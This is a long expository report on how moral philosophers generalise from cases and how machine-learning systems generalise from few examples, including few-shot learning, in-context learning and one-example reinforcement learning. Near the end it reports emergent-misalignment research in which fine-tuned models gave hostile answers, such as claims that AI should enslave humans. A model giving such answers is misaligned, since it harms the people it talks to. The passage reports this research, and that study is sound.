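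Anyone who accepts the majority verdict in every case must reject the means principle because of Loop and the redirection principle because of Trapdoor. That leaves the force principle, which few philosophers would accept, since it is hard to see why killing a man with a lever should be easier to justify than killing him by hand. It also fails in the well-known case in which a surgeon could kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Nearly everyone condemns this, and few would be likely to change their minds if the surgeon released the fatal dose by pressing a button. So none of the three principles fits every common verdict, and anyone who wants a principle must either modify one of them or reject a verdict.

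### Working outward from clear cases

One response is to do without a general principle. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin defended this approach in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). Casuistry was the method of Catholic moralists who started with a paradigm, a case so clear that people agree about it without a theory, and then asked how closely a harder case resembled it. Medieval moralists, for example, condemned lending at interest, and their paradigm was a loan to a poor neighbour. Later casuists came to allow some interest on loans between merchants, which differed from the paradigm because the lender gave up a chance to use the money profitably.

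Jonsen and Toulmin argued partly from their work in the 1970s with a US national commission on the ethics of medical research, whose members had very different religious and philosophical views. The members usually agreed about particular kinds of research, but disagreed when they used principles to explain their conclusions. If people are surer of their judgments about cases than of any principle, it seems perverse to require a principle before accepting those judgments.

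Casuists face a difficulty because a new case can resemble more than one paradigm. Loop is like Switch because the bystander diverts a trolley, and like Footbridge because the rescue depends on someone's body. To classify Loop, a casuist has to decide which resemblance matters more, which is close to choosing between the redirection principle and the means principle. Casuists can reply that they need to decide this only for Loop, much as a judge can distinguish a precedent without stating a rule for every later case. This is a good reply for a hospital committee with one patient to consider.

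Reasoning from a paradigm case is less helpful if people are wrong about the paradigm. Hanson (2002), in *Why Health Is Not Special*, quotes a warning from the bioethicist John Arras that some of our strongest convictions may be "the fruit of profoundly unjust social practices". In a slave-owning society, for example, people may think a slave's duty to obey is the clearest case of all. Casuists can criticise one paradigm by comparing it with others, but they then have to decide which to give up.

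### Adjusting principles and verdicts to each other

John Rawls gave the best-known account of how to make that choice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and called its goal reflective equilibrium. It works roughly as follows:

1. Start with considered judgments. Leave out those you made hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when you stood to gain from the answer.
2. Look for principles that would account for the judgments that remain.
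3. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, revise whichever you have less reason to keep.
4. Continue until the principles and judgments agree.

Suppose someone is confident about Switch, Footbridge and the surgeon, but hesitates over Loop. The means principle fits the three firm verdicts, so they adopt it and conclude that diverting the trolley in Loop is wrong. They revise their view of Trapdoor in the same way. They have used the principle to correct two verdicts, which they wouldn't have done through casuistry alone.

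But another person might be certain that diverting the trolley in Loop is permissible. They would reject the means principle, adopt the redirection principle, and also reach equilibrium. The method doesn't determine which of them is right. Rawls's defenders, notably Norman Daniels, answer that people should also test their principles against rival moral theories and what they know about psychology and society. This may bring the two people closer to agreement. Defenders can also point out that anyone who rejects an equilibrium has to rely on some moral judgment of their own. That is true, but it shows only that the method is hard to avoid, since a consistent set of principles and verdicts can still be entirely mistaken.

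### Does a factor count the same everywhere?

Casuistry and reflective equilibrium both use people's judgments about one case to decide another. Philosophers often do this with a pair of cases that differ in a single factor. *The Significance of Value Additivity* describes a famous pair by James Rachels. In one case, a man plans to drown his cousin and does so. In the other, a man with the same plan finds his cousin already drowning and lets him die. Neither man seems to behave worse than the other. Rachels concluded that the bare difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter morally, so it can't make active euthanasia worse than passive euthanasia.

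Shelly Kagan objected in "The Additive Fallacy" (1988) that such arguments assume each factor adds the same amount whatever else is true of the case. Let K be 1 if the agent kills and 0 if the agent lets someone die, let M be 1 if the motive is malicious and 0 if it isn't, and let W measure how wrong the act is. Here are two possible theories, with b and c as fixed weights:

W = bM + cK

W = bM + cK(1 − M)

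In Rachels's pair, both men are malicious, so M is 1. If they behave equally badly, the additive theory implies that c is 0 and that killing is never worse in itself. On the other theory, the last term disappears whenever M is 1, so the pair provides no information about c. Killing might still be worse than letting die for a doctor, who acts without malice. To find out, we would need a pair of cases in which M is 0.

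Greene's trolley experiments found an interaction of this kind in people's judgments. Personal force affected these judgments when the death was a means of saving the five, but not when it was a side effect. Anyone who had tested only side-effect cases would have concluded that people don't care about personal force.

Defenders of matched pairs can reply that we could learn nothing from cases unless a factor's effect usually carried over from one to the next. With ten yes-or-no factors, an additive theory has 11 numbers to settle, one weight for each factor and a starting value. A theory that allows every possible interaction has 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and nobody has that many reliable verdicts. This is a good reason to try the additive theory first, but it isn't evidence that the theory is true. The philosopher Timothy Williamson suspects that the theory's appeal comes partly from a mental habit.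 He argues in *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* that people combine reasons as if putting weights on a scale, and that this gives some wrong results because it forces the reasons to add up.

Jonathan Dancy goes further than Kagan in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004). He holds that a fact that counts in favour of an action in one case may count for nothing, or against it, in another. If I borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you, but not if you stole it from the library. Similarly, the fact that a death is a means might count heavily against pushing the man in Footbridge and not at all against diverting the trolley in Loop. Dancy calls this view particularism. It holds that moral judgment doesn't depend on principles, and that people become better judges by considering many cases rather than by extracting a rule from them.

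Generalists, who think morality does depend on principles, have several answers. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge point out that one can write the exception into the principle, so that borrowing a book gives you a reason to return it unless the lender stole it. Dancy doubts that the list of exceptions would ever end. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in 2000 that people learn to use words like "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases, so the examples must share some pattern. Their argument for a shared pattern is persuasive, but a learner might recognise a pattern that nobody can state, and particularists could accept that such patterns exist.

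A different answer is to let principles have exceptions without listing them. *Moral Principles as Generics* (2023) compares "lying is wrong" with "tigers are striped", which remains true even if some tigers aren't. We can't tell from such sentences how common the exceptions are. We accept that ducks lay eggs, although only adult females do, and that ticks carry Lyme disease, although only about 1 per cent of them do. But we don't accept that books are paperbacks, even though most are.

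Reading moral principles as generics, like "tigers are striped", makes them much easier to defend but much less useful for deciding new cases. Someone could know that using a person's death as a means is wrong in this sense and still not know whether Loop is an exception. *Moral Principles as Generics* accepts that such principles may be poor guides to particular actions, but holds that they may still be important in moral education. They aren't rules in this report's sense, because a rule settles every case of its kind.

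### Must a principle be plausible in itself?

Howard Nye thinks philosophers give too much weight to verdicts about cases when they assess principles. In a chapter of Daly's *The Palgrave Handbook of Philosophical Methods* (2015), he argues that cases can suggest a principle or help us understand it, but that a principle's conflict with a verdict is never in itself a reason to reject the principle. He thinks we should judge a principle by whether it seems true when we consider it alone and are clear about what it means.

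His main argument is that fitting principles to verdicts preserves any prejudice that runs through them. He imagines an English aristocrat who beats his peasants for trivial reasons but is careful never to mistreat a gentleman. The principle that best fits the aristocrat's verdicts is that there is less reason not to beat someone who isn't a gentleman. Looking for the simplest pattern won't expose the prejudice, because the simplest pattern includes it, and only the occasional kind judgment will look out of place. But if someone asks the aristocrat what a gentleman is, he will have to mention parents, education and manners. He may then see that none of these affects how bad it is to hurt someone.

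Nye applies the same test to Peter Singer's principle that it is wrong not to prevent serious harm when doing so requires only a trivial sacrifice. The principle implies that we must ruin a $200 pair of shoes to save a drowning child, and also that we must give $200 to an aid organisation that would do at least as much good with it. Many people think the gift is optional. Nye finds that this judgment doesn't make the principle less plausible, so he rejects the judgment.

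A rival principle is that nobody has to do more because other people fail to do their share. Nye discusses a case in which two children are drowning and the only other adult walks away. You have ruined your shoes saving one child, and you could save the other by ruining a $200 jacket. The rival principle would allow you to leave without saving the second child. Nye thinks the case counts against the principle by showing how petty it is, rather than by producing a judgment that conflicts with it. This distinction is fine enough that someone who had just given up a principle because of such a case might not be able to say which of the two reasons had persuaded them.

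The force principle fails this test, since muscular effort seems no more relevant to whether a killing is wrong than skin colour does. The means principle is much more plausible. But the principle that it is better for one person to die than five is too, and the two conflict in Footbridge. If we can't use the verdict that pushing is wrong to choose between them, we need a way to compare their plausibility, and people disagree about that as much as they do about cases. Nye accepts that a principle can seem plausible and be false. He relies on clarifying the principle to expose the mistake, as happened with the aristocrat, but both trolley principles are already fairly clear.

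Makin (2012), in *The Method of Moral Hypothesis*, takes the opposite view, that we are right to reject any general principle that conflicts with a strongly held verdict. He thinks it is a mistake to treat verdicts as evidence at all. If you say there is a raccoon in the house, I can ask how you know, and you might mention paw prints. They are evidence of the raccoon, but they aren't why it is there. If you say it would be wrong to tell Jones a certain story, I will ask why, and you might answer that it would hurt her feelings, which is what makes it wrong. Makin thinks moral knowledge consists in seeing such reasons, and that nobody gains it by inferring a principle from verdicts the way we infer a raccoon from paw prints.

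This seems right about how we justify moral claims to one another, but the aristocrat also holds his verdicts strongly. Makin can fairly reply that the aristocrat has no good answer when asked why a peasant's pain matters less. But Makin would then be criticising the verdict by examining the reason for it, which is largely what Nye recommends.

### Learning a rule from its violations

How much we should trust verdicts also depends on where they come from. Some philosophers and psychologists trace the distinctions people draw between cases to emotion, and others to an innate moral grammar like the one Noam Chomsky proposed for language. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) proposes that people learn these distinctions by ordinary statistical reasoning.

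Judgment Misguided's *Learning social rules* (2016) summarises a study in which people were given examples of violations of a new rule and asked what else would break it. When every example described someone doing something that caused an outcome, people applied the rule to other acts that caused similar outcomes, but not to someone who merely failed to prevent such an outcome.

Suppose a child hears that Ann broke a rule by spilling water on the floor. The rule might forbid only causing puddles, or it might also forbid leaving a puddle one finds. If half of the violations of the broader rule consist of leaving puddles, then by the size principle each example of spilling doubles the odds in favour of the narrower rule. A child who only ever hears about spills should therefore conclude that leaving a puddle is allowed.

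People don't need many examples, though. According to *Moral empiricism and the bias for act based rules* (2017), participants in the 2016 experiments inferred that a rule covered only acts after seeing a single violation. In the puddle example, one violation would only double the odds. The later paper suggests that people have formed an overhypothesis, like the one about bags of marbles, because most of the rules they have learned cover only acts. If nine out of ten familiar rules are like that, the odds start at 9 to 1, and one example raises them to 18 to 1, or about 95 per cent. The paper reports three further studies as evidence that people use information about violations to form such overhypotheses. In *Rational rules*, Nichols extends the approach to other features of moral systems.

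This could explain why people feel so sure that killing is worse than letting die, but it doesn't show that they are right. Judgment Misguided notes that the inference is rational in the sense that applies to learning a concept. The child correctly infers which rule the adults are enforcing. The aristocrat's children could learn by the same reasoning that the rule against beating people covers only gentlemen.

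### Fitting the mistakes

If some judgments about cases are mistaken, a principle that fits all of them must fit the mistakes too. Cass Sunstein suggests that some deeply held moral beliefs come from mental shortcuts that usually work but sometimes go wrong. When there are many cases, even a low error rate makes at least one mistake likely. In *Moral Overfitting*, Powers (2024) counts 25 separate cases under "trolley problem" in the index of a 2022 book by Frances Kamm. If each judgment had an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all 25 were right would be 0.95²⁵, or about 28 per cent.

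Scientists have the same problem with measurements. Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, a draft chapter of his book *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2024), explains that one can always find a curve that passes exactly through every point on a graph, if one allows its equation enough adjustable numbers. Suppose the true relation is y = x, and a scientist takes five measurements, one of which is wrong:

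| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Measurement | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | none yet |
| Curve through all five points | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 16 |
| Best straight line | 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 6.2 |

The curve y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 4)(x − 5)/4 fits the data perfectly, but it turns the error of 1 at x = 3 into an error of 10 at x = 6. The straight line misses every measurement, but its prediction at x = 6 is only 0.2 too high. The line also misses the bad measurement by much more than the others, which gives the scientist a reason to check that measurement, while the curve fits them all equally well and gives no reason to check any.

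Something similar can happen to the means principle. Suppose the principle is correct, and the common verdict that one may divert the trolley in Loop is a mistake. A philosopher who trusts the verdict adds an exception: one may use a death as a means if it results from redirecting an existing threat. The new principle fits Switch, Footbridge, Loop and the surgeon. Now imagine that a doctor has five patients who need organs, and poisonous gas is drifting towards a sixth patient. The new principle would let the doctor redirect the gas towards a healthy visitor and use the visitor's organs to save the five.

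Williamson thinks that much of philosophy is prone to this problem because philosophers readily treat one apparent counterexample as a refutation. He borrows the term "error-fragile" for such a method, since a single wrong verdict can permanently eliminate a true theory. He thinks philosophers should keep using thought experiments, just as scientists should keep measuring, but should prefer theories with fewer adjustable parts, so that mistaken verdicts are easier to notice.

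How strong this preference should be depends on how often one expects verdicts to be wrong. Hanson, an economist, had already compared reflective equilibrium to curve-fitting in 2002, with verdicts as the data and principles as the curve. Choosing a principle this way also requires a view of how likely each one was before considering any cases. Suppose a complicated principle fits all ten verdicts, a simple one fits eight, and one initially thought the simple principle 100 times more likely. If each verdict has an independent chance e of being wrong, the verdicts favour the complicated principle by ((1 − e)/e)² to 1.

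| Chance that a verdict is wrong | Verdicts favour the complicated principle by | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,801 to 1 | complicated, 98 to 1 |
| 5% | 361 to 1 | complicated, 3.6 to 1 |
| 20% | 16 to 1 | simple, 6.25 to 1 |

If the same bias produced both of the verdicts that don't fit the simple principle, they should count for less than two independent ones, which further strengthens the case for that principle. Hanson looks for two signs of error in particular. One is that a verdict has an accidental origin, so people with a slightly different history would not share it. The other is that it quietly benefits the person who makes it, or that person's group. He argues that common beliefs about health care show both signs. Hanson adds that the more error one expects, the more one should favour simple principles that depend less on context. This might lead all the way to utilitarianism,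 on which the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, but he says it need not.

Powers gives the historical example of Immanuel Kant, who held that we must treat every person as an end and never merely as a means, yet also accepted the husband's superiority over his wife. Powers doesn't claim to explain how Kant came to hold both views, but adding a special clause to the general principle to fit what people around him took for granted would produce the same combination. Besides accommodating one bad verdict, such a clause would also support unequal pay and the exclusion of women from public life.

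### Remedies, and what simplicity can miss

Scientists often hold back some of their data and use it to test the finished model. A philosopher could try this by settling on a principle before thinking about the Loop and Trapdoor cases. Powers doubts that it would help much in ethics, because it is unclear which verdicts to hold back or whether there are enough good ones to spare. She also doesn't think philosophers should follow the majority of existing theories, because theories mostly agree about easy cases such as breaking a promise, while philosophers want to settle the disputed ones.

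Powers thinks philosophers should give most weight to cases that they can produce with a simple recipe and evaluate in the same way. Switch and Footbridge both come from the recipe "harm one person to save several". In one of Kamm's cases, a deadly tractor is also heading for the five, and the trolley will hit someone whose body stops the tractor. If an otherwise good principle leads to a strange answer there, Powers suggests that we might keep the principle unchanged and conclude that it wasn't meant for such cases.

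This is sensible advice for someone who wants a rough guide to action, but it leaves open how simple a recipe has to be. Loop follows the same recipe as Switch except for a few extra metres of track. Strange cases can also be useful because, like laboratory experiments, they separate factors that normally occur together. Powers concedes that some cases like the tractor may be very important, and that anyone looking for moral laws without exceptions must take all such cases into account.

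Another remedy is to explain away particular verdicts. Williamson sets demanding conditions for this when he discusses theories of knowledge. The critic must identify the mental shortcut responsible, give independent evidence that people use it, and show how it produces the verdict. Greene's experiments partly meet these conditions for personal force, but they don't show which verdict to drop. Physical contact may make pushing the man seem worse than it is, or distance may make the trapdoor seem better than it is. Nye makes a similar point about Loop. If people's answers change with the order of the questions, some must be wrong, but the change doesn't show which.

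Simplicity can't settle the matter either, because morality may be complicated. W. D. Ross argued in 1930 that we have several basic duties, such as keeping promises, repaying kindness and not harming others, and that no formula ranks them. The exception for self-defence makes the rule against killing more complicated, but almost nobody thinks the rule would be better without it. Powers therefore uses simplicity only to break ties between equally good principles. Even Williamson, who wants philosophers to value simplicity more, describes a case in which an extra parameter was a great advance. Around 1960 Saul Kripke added possible worlds to the standard models of logic, which gave logicians a new account of necessity and possibility.

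We can tell that an addition like Kripke's is fruitful because it solves problems it wasn't designed for. That kind of success is harder to recognise in ethics. As Powers observes, a forecaster who adds a term to a weather model can check the next day's weather, but it is much less obvious when one should turn a trolley. A philosopher who adds an exception to the means principle can test it only against further judgments, which may reflect the same bias that produced the verdict on Loop.

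## How do machine-learning systems generalise from a few examples?

Machine-learning researchers can check a rule more easily than moral philosophers can, because they usually have plenty of new cases with known answers. Some systems pass this check after very few examples. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) describes a neural network that was given one drawing of each of five unfamiliar handwritten characters and then recognised new drawings of them 98.7 per cent of the time. But the network had already been trained on 1,200 other characters, each drawn by 20 people.

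In few-shot learning, a system can generally learn a new task from a few examples because it has already learned from a great many examples of other tasks. That training gives it an inductive bias, much as earlier bags of marbles gave a learner an overhypothesis about the next bag.

### Practising how to learn

A neural network's output depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. Training usually works by gradient descent, in which a program calculates how the error on the examples would change if each parameter rose slightly, then adjusts each one slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A network may have millions of parameters, so countless settings fit five examples, and the setting that training reaches depends heavily on the parameters' starting values.

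Meta-learning means using many practice tasks to make a system better at learning new ones. Finn and colleagues' method, MAML, does this by searching for a good choice of a network's starting parameters, θ. Let Lᵢ(θ) be the network's error on practice task i.

1. Draw several practice tasks, with a few examples of each.
2. For each task, begin at θ and take one small step that reduces the error on its examples. This is the inner loop, and it gives each task its own parameters θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ). The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which the error rises fastest, and α sets the size of the step.
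3. Test each adapted network on fresh examples of the same task.
4. Change θ itself so as to reduce the total error on those tests. This is the outer loop, θ ← θ − β∇ΣLᵢ(θᵢ′), where β is another step size.
5. Repeat with new tasks.

The outer loop scores a starting point θ by how well the network performs after the inner step. A good θ may therefore perform badly on every task at first, provided that training on a few examples quickly improves performance.

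In one experiment, each task was a sine wave with its own height and horizontal shift, and the network had to reproduce a new wave from a few points. Countless curves pass through any five points, but someone who knows that the curve is a sine wave of this kind has only two numbers to find. After practising with MAML, the network could reproduce a wave from five points, even in the half of the range where it had seen none. A second network, which had practised by fitting all the waves at once without the inner loop, couldn't adapt to five points because the practice waves had different values at the same input.

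Photographs were much harder. The network had to sort pictures into five unfamiliar categories, so guessing would have been right 20 per cent of the time. The network was right 48.7 per cent of the time with one photograph of each category, and 63.1 per cent with five. Ordinary training followed by adjustment on the same photographs gave 28.9 and 49.8 per cent. The practice clearly helped, but with one example of each category the network was still wrong more often than right.

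### Examples in the prompt

In 2020 OpenAI's researchers showed with GPT-3 that a large language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this ability, called in-context learning, with a prompt that pairs "maison" with "house" and "chat" with "cat", then gives "chien", and the model continues with "dog".

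More examples usually helped GPT-3, but a single one could lower its score. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it scored 76.2 per cent with no examples, 72.5 with one and 86.4 with several. OpenAI's researchers suggested that the model might need several examples to recognise the fill-in-the-blank format they had used.

Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference. To predict the next word well, a language model must pick up what kind of text it has in front of it, since a recipe continues differently from a contract. A prompt full of French words and their English equivalents resembles a bilingual word list, and the likeliest continuation is another translation. If t ranges over the tasks that the model met in training,

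P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | t, prompt) × P(t | prompt)

Each example changes P(t | prompt), the weight on each task, just as numbers such as 16 and 8 changed the odds between "even numbers" and "powers of two". On this account, the examples mainly help the model locate a task it has already learned. Xie and colleagues trained small models on artificial text from a mixture of hidden processes. The models could then learn from examples in a prompt, but not when the examples came from a process missing from their training.

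### Twenty unknown coefficients

It is hard to test this account on a large language model, because nobody can list all the tasks in its training text. Garg and colleagues therefore trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on nothing but linear functions of the form

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

Each prompt used new random coefficients w₁ to w₂₀. It contained several examples, each with 20 input numbers and the resulting y, and ended with an input for which the network had to supply y.

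Each example gives one equation in the function's 20 unknown coefficients, so 20 independent examples without errors determine the function. With k examples, where k is less than 20, the best available method is least squares, which here chooses the smallest coefficients that fit the examples. Its average error is 1 − k/20, on a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1.

| Examples in the prompt | Error of least squares | Error of the trained network |
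|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | about the same |
| 10 | 0.5 | about the same |
| 20 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.0006 |

After ten examples, the network's error averaged 0.5 but varied widely with the new input. When the new input repeated one of the ten examples, the error was 0.001. When it was at right angles to every example, so that the examples gave no information about it, the error was close to 1. These results match Alpay and Alakkad's criterion for when examples determine an answer.

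The network needed few examples of each new function, but it had been trained on 32 million others. Even the most similar of these would have given an error of about 0.2, so the network wasn't simply looking up the best match. When Garg and colleagues trained a network on only 10,000 different functions, its error after 40 examples was still close to the original network's, although the best match among the 10,000 would have given an error of about 0.5.

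This is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the Bayesian account, in which the only candidates are the tasks met in training. In a 2023 study by Allan Raventós and colleagues, networks trained on few functions behaved as if no others were possible, but networks trained on more than a certain number behaved as if any linear function might come up. The Bayesian account can still hold if the candidates include new tasks of a familiar kind, but it then has to explain how the network arrived at the right kind.

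Training can also teach a narrower bias. A network trained on functions with only three nonzero coefficients out of 20 had an error of 0.09 after ten examples, where least squares would average 0.5. But the bias stops helping when the inputs change. With 40 examples, the original network's error rose from 0.0006 to 0.30 when the inputs were a third of their usual size, and to 0.58 when they were three times their usual size. Least squares makes no error in either case. The network had therefore learned a procedure that closely imitates least squares on the mix of problems it was trained on, but does so less well on others. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) reports that such networks imitate different standard methods depending on their size and the noise in the data.

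### What demonstrations contribute

In 2022 Sewon Min and colleagues tested whether the worked examples in a prompt, often called demonstrations, need correct labels. They replaced the correct labels with random ones in tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review, and accuracy typically fell by no more than five percentage points. The models benefited from seeing the range of possible labels, the kind of text involved and the format, but pairing each text with its correct label helped them little.

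The Bayesian account can explain this. Suppose a model's training makes the ordinary meaning of "good" and "bad" 1,000 times more probable than the reverse, and the model gives each label a 30 per cent chance of being wrong. Each reversed label then multiplies the odds in favour of the reversed task by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and each correct label divides them by the same amount. If 16 random labels split evenly, they cancel out and the odds stay at 1,000 to 1 for the ordinary meaning. Even ten reversed labels and six correct ones leave the odds at 34 to 1 for the ordinary meaning. But if all 16 labels are reversed, the odds become about 770 to 1 for the reversed task.

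Later experiments found that large models do respond to consistently reversed labels. Jerry Wei and colleagues reported in 2023 that small models mostly ignored the reversal, while the largest followed it often enough that their accuracy against the true labels fell well below 50 per cent. In the same year Jane Pan and colleagues separated recognising a familiar task from learning a new pairing of inputs and labels. They found that learning improved with larger models and more demonstrations, while recognition hardly improved with either. Jannik Kossen and colleagues found that labels in the prompt influence predictions but can't fully override the preferences a model acquired in training. So Min and colleagues' result still holds for recognising familiar tasks, but it doesn't mean that language models ignore labels in general.

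In the film reviews labelled "good", "good" and "bad", the good ones were also the long ones, so either sentiment or length could explain the labels. Chenglei Si and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 models demonstrations in which two features predicted the label equally well, then tested them on texts where the features disagreed. The models relied much more on sentiment than on surface features such as punctuation. An instruction or a more meaningful label could often change which feature a model used, but this was difficult when the model's initial bias was strong.

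A preference for sentiment helps when the person who wrote the demonstrations meant sentiment. Other preferences are accidents of the training text. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes an awkwardly worded Russian question about how long crows sit on their eggs. With no demonstrations, the model replied that a crow lays four to six eggs. After one demonstration, which asked when Pushkin was born, it gave the breeding season. After two short demonstrations, it gave the intended answer, 18 to 19 days. The demonstrations contained nothing about crows, so they can't have taught the model what the question meant.

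Yandex found a stranger effect when it asked for writers' ages. The synthetic training data often contained dates that nobody had asked for.

| Demonstration | Lermontov, who died in 1841 | Pelevin, who is alive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 years (1814–1841) | 63 years (born in 1962) |
| Pushkin's year of birth | 1814 | 63 years |
| Pushkin's years of birth and death | 1814–1841 | 63 years |
| Answers without dates | 26 years | 63 years |

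In the second row, the model generalised from one demonstration to something like "give the year of birth if the person is dead". That rule fits the demonstration, because Pushkin is dead, but few people would think of it. Yandex then trained the model on reworded and more varied versions of the same material, and no longer saw either effect on the examples it tried. Yandex asked only one model a handful of questions, but the results suggest that varied training data can make a model less sensitive to accidental features of a prompt.

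### Training on one mathematics problem

Demonstrations leave a model's parameters unchanged, but reinforcement learning updates them. The model attempts problems, a program scores each final answer, and training raises the probability of attempts that score better than average. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this method with a single problem to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model that already specialised in mathematics.

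Training a model on one geometry problem raised its score on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 36.0 to 73.6 per cent. Its average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6 to 35.7 per cent. Training on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one gave almost the same results, 73.6 and 35.9 per cent.

Another problem that worked well asked for the wind speed that would produce a certain pressure on a sail. The model trained on this one example, attempting it 1,024 times in every training step, or about 1.9 million times over 1,860 steps. Within 100 steps it was solving the sail problem almost every time, yet its scores on other problems kept rising. By the end, its solutions to the sail problem mixed correct working with gibberish in several languages, but its solutions to new problems were still readable, and it solved 74 per cent of MATH500.

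It is tempting to conclude that the model drew a general principle of mathematical reasoning from one problem. But it could already do most of the sail problem before any training. The last step was to find the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, and 57.8 per cent of the untrained model's answers were 12.7 or 12.70. The stored answer was 12.8, which is slightly wrong. Wang and colleagues tried changing it:

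| Answer that earned the reward | Best MATH500 score |
|---|---|
| No training | 36.0% |
| 12.8, as stored | 74.8% |
| 12.7, the correct value | 73.4% |
| 4, wrong but sometimes guessed | 57.0% |
| A large number the model never guessed | 64.4% |
| No reward, only encouragement to vary its output | 63.4% |

The last row accounts for 27.4 points of the improvement, which the model can't have learned from a correct answer because it received no reward. Some of the improvement came from fixing the format. The untrained model sometimes repeated a meaningless word and never gave a final answer, which counts as a failure even if the model knows the mathematics. Wang and colleagues think format explains most of the gain from some problems and a similarly large part of the gain from the full set, but they found an improvement beyond format from the sail problem. They conclude that the untrained model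 already had the reasoning ability.

Other results support them. Nearly every problem they tried on its own raised the score by about 30 points, and a problem didn't reliably help most with its own branch of mathematics. If the model had been generalising from the content of its one example, the choice of example should have mattered more. The sail problem raised the score of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model from a different family, only from 40.8 to 45.8 per cent. Also in 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues found that even random rewards improved a larger Qwen mathematics model by about 21 points on the same benchmark, but did little for other model families. Mingqi Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models could often complete MATH500 questions from their opening words, which suggests that the questions had been in the training data.

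There is still some evidence that the example's content matters. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a specially written problem combining several subjects worked better than any single natural one. The model may have learned more from the combined problem, or the problem may have drawn on more of what the model had already learned.

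*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined the same dispute for ordinary reinforcement learning on a large set of problems. On 120 difficult competition problems, a model solved 10.0 per cent at the first attempt before training and 19.3 per cent afterwards. Forcing the untrained model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised its score to 13.2 per cent. Zhang and colleagues then had the untrained model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next words or word fragments. These substitutions made up about 4 per cent of the text and raised the score to 18.4 per cent.

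The untrained model could therefore carry out nearly all of the reasoning once something else had made a few of the decisions. Those decisions were not trivial, because the score was only 14.7 per cent when Zhang and colleagues inserted the untrained model's own most likely continuation at such points. One could reasonably call choosing the next step a skill learned in training. That would be much less to learn than a new principle of mathematics, and the model had thousands of problems from which to learn it.

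### Thousands of examples of one kind

A model can also generalise far too widely from a large number of examples. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a smaller, specialised set of data. The set contained 6,000 examples of an assistant answering requests for computer code with code that had security flaws, without mentioning the flaws. The resulting model wrote insecure code, and about 20 per cent of its answers to a selection of questions unrelated to programming were harmful or hostile, such as claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues called this change emergent misalignment.

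All 6,000 examples fit the rule "write insecure code when asked for code", but they also fit "harm the person you are talking to". A single friendly answer to a question about cooking would distinguish the two rules, but every example was about code. More examples of this kind could not separate them, just as examining more emeralds before time t could not separate "all emeralds are green" from "all emeralds are grue".

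Betley and colleagues also ran a version in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same, but the broad misalignment almost disappeared. As with the stolen coat, the stated reason ruled out an interpretation that the examples alone allowed.

Variety within the narrow topic had the opposite effect. When Betley and colleagues trained a model on only 500 different examples, repeated to keep the amount of training the same, it became less misaligned than with 6,000. This makes sense if many different flaws are stronger evidence of a common cause, such as a malicious assistant, than a few flaws seen many times. So a varied set of examples isn't enough unless the examples vary in the respects on which the rival rules disagree.

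Later in 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues obtained the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Up to 40 per cent of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. To produce a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to add a penalty for changes to its behaviour on other subjects, because the general behaviour required a smaller change to the parameters. Gradient descent seems to have been biased towards the broader rule, although a person would probably have described the examples by the narrower one.

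Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also change how a model behaves in unrelated conversations. In December 2025 Betley and colleagues described a model they had fine-tuned to use outdated names for bird species. In other conversations, it then behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and named the electric telegraph as an important recent invention. The examples fit the rule "use old names for birds", but they also fit the broader pattern of writing like someone from the nineteenth century, when most of the text containing those names was written.

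## Do language models find the rule that was intended?

Asking the model trained on old bird names about recent inventions showed that it had learned a wider rule. A puzzle with one right answer shows less about which rule a model learned, because the model can reach that answer with the intended rule or a different one. Language models now score very highly on such puzzles, so some researchers have started asking them to state the rule as well.

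The best-known are the ARC grid puzzles described earlier, which François Chollet published in 2019. Models normally receive the grids as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour, and an answer counts only if every cell is right. Chollet built the puzzles from ideas that people acquire very early, and he wanted solvers to assume that a simple combination of those ideas is more likely than a complicated one, so the puzzles are in effect written to suit an inductive bias he chose.

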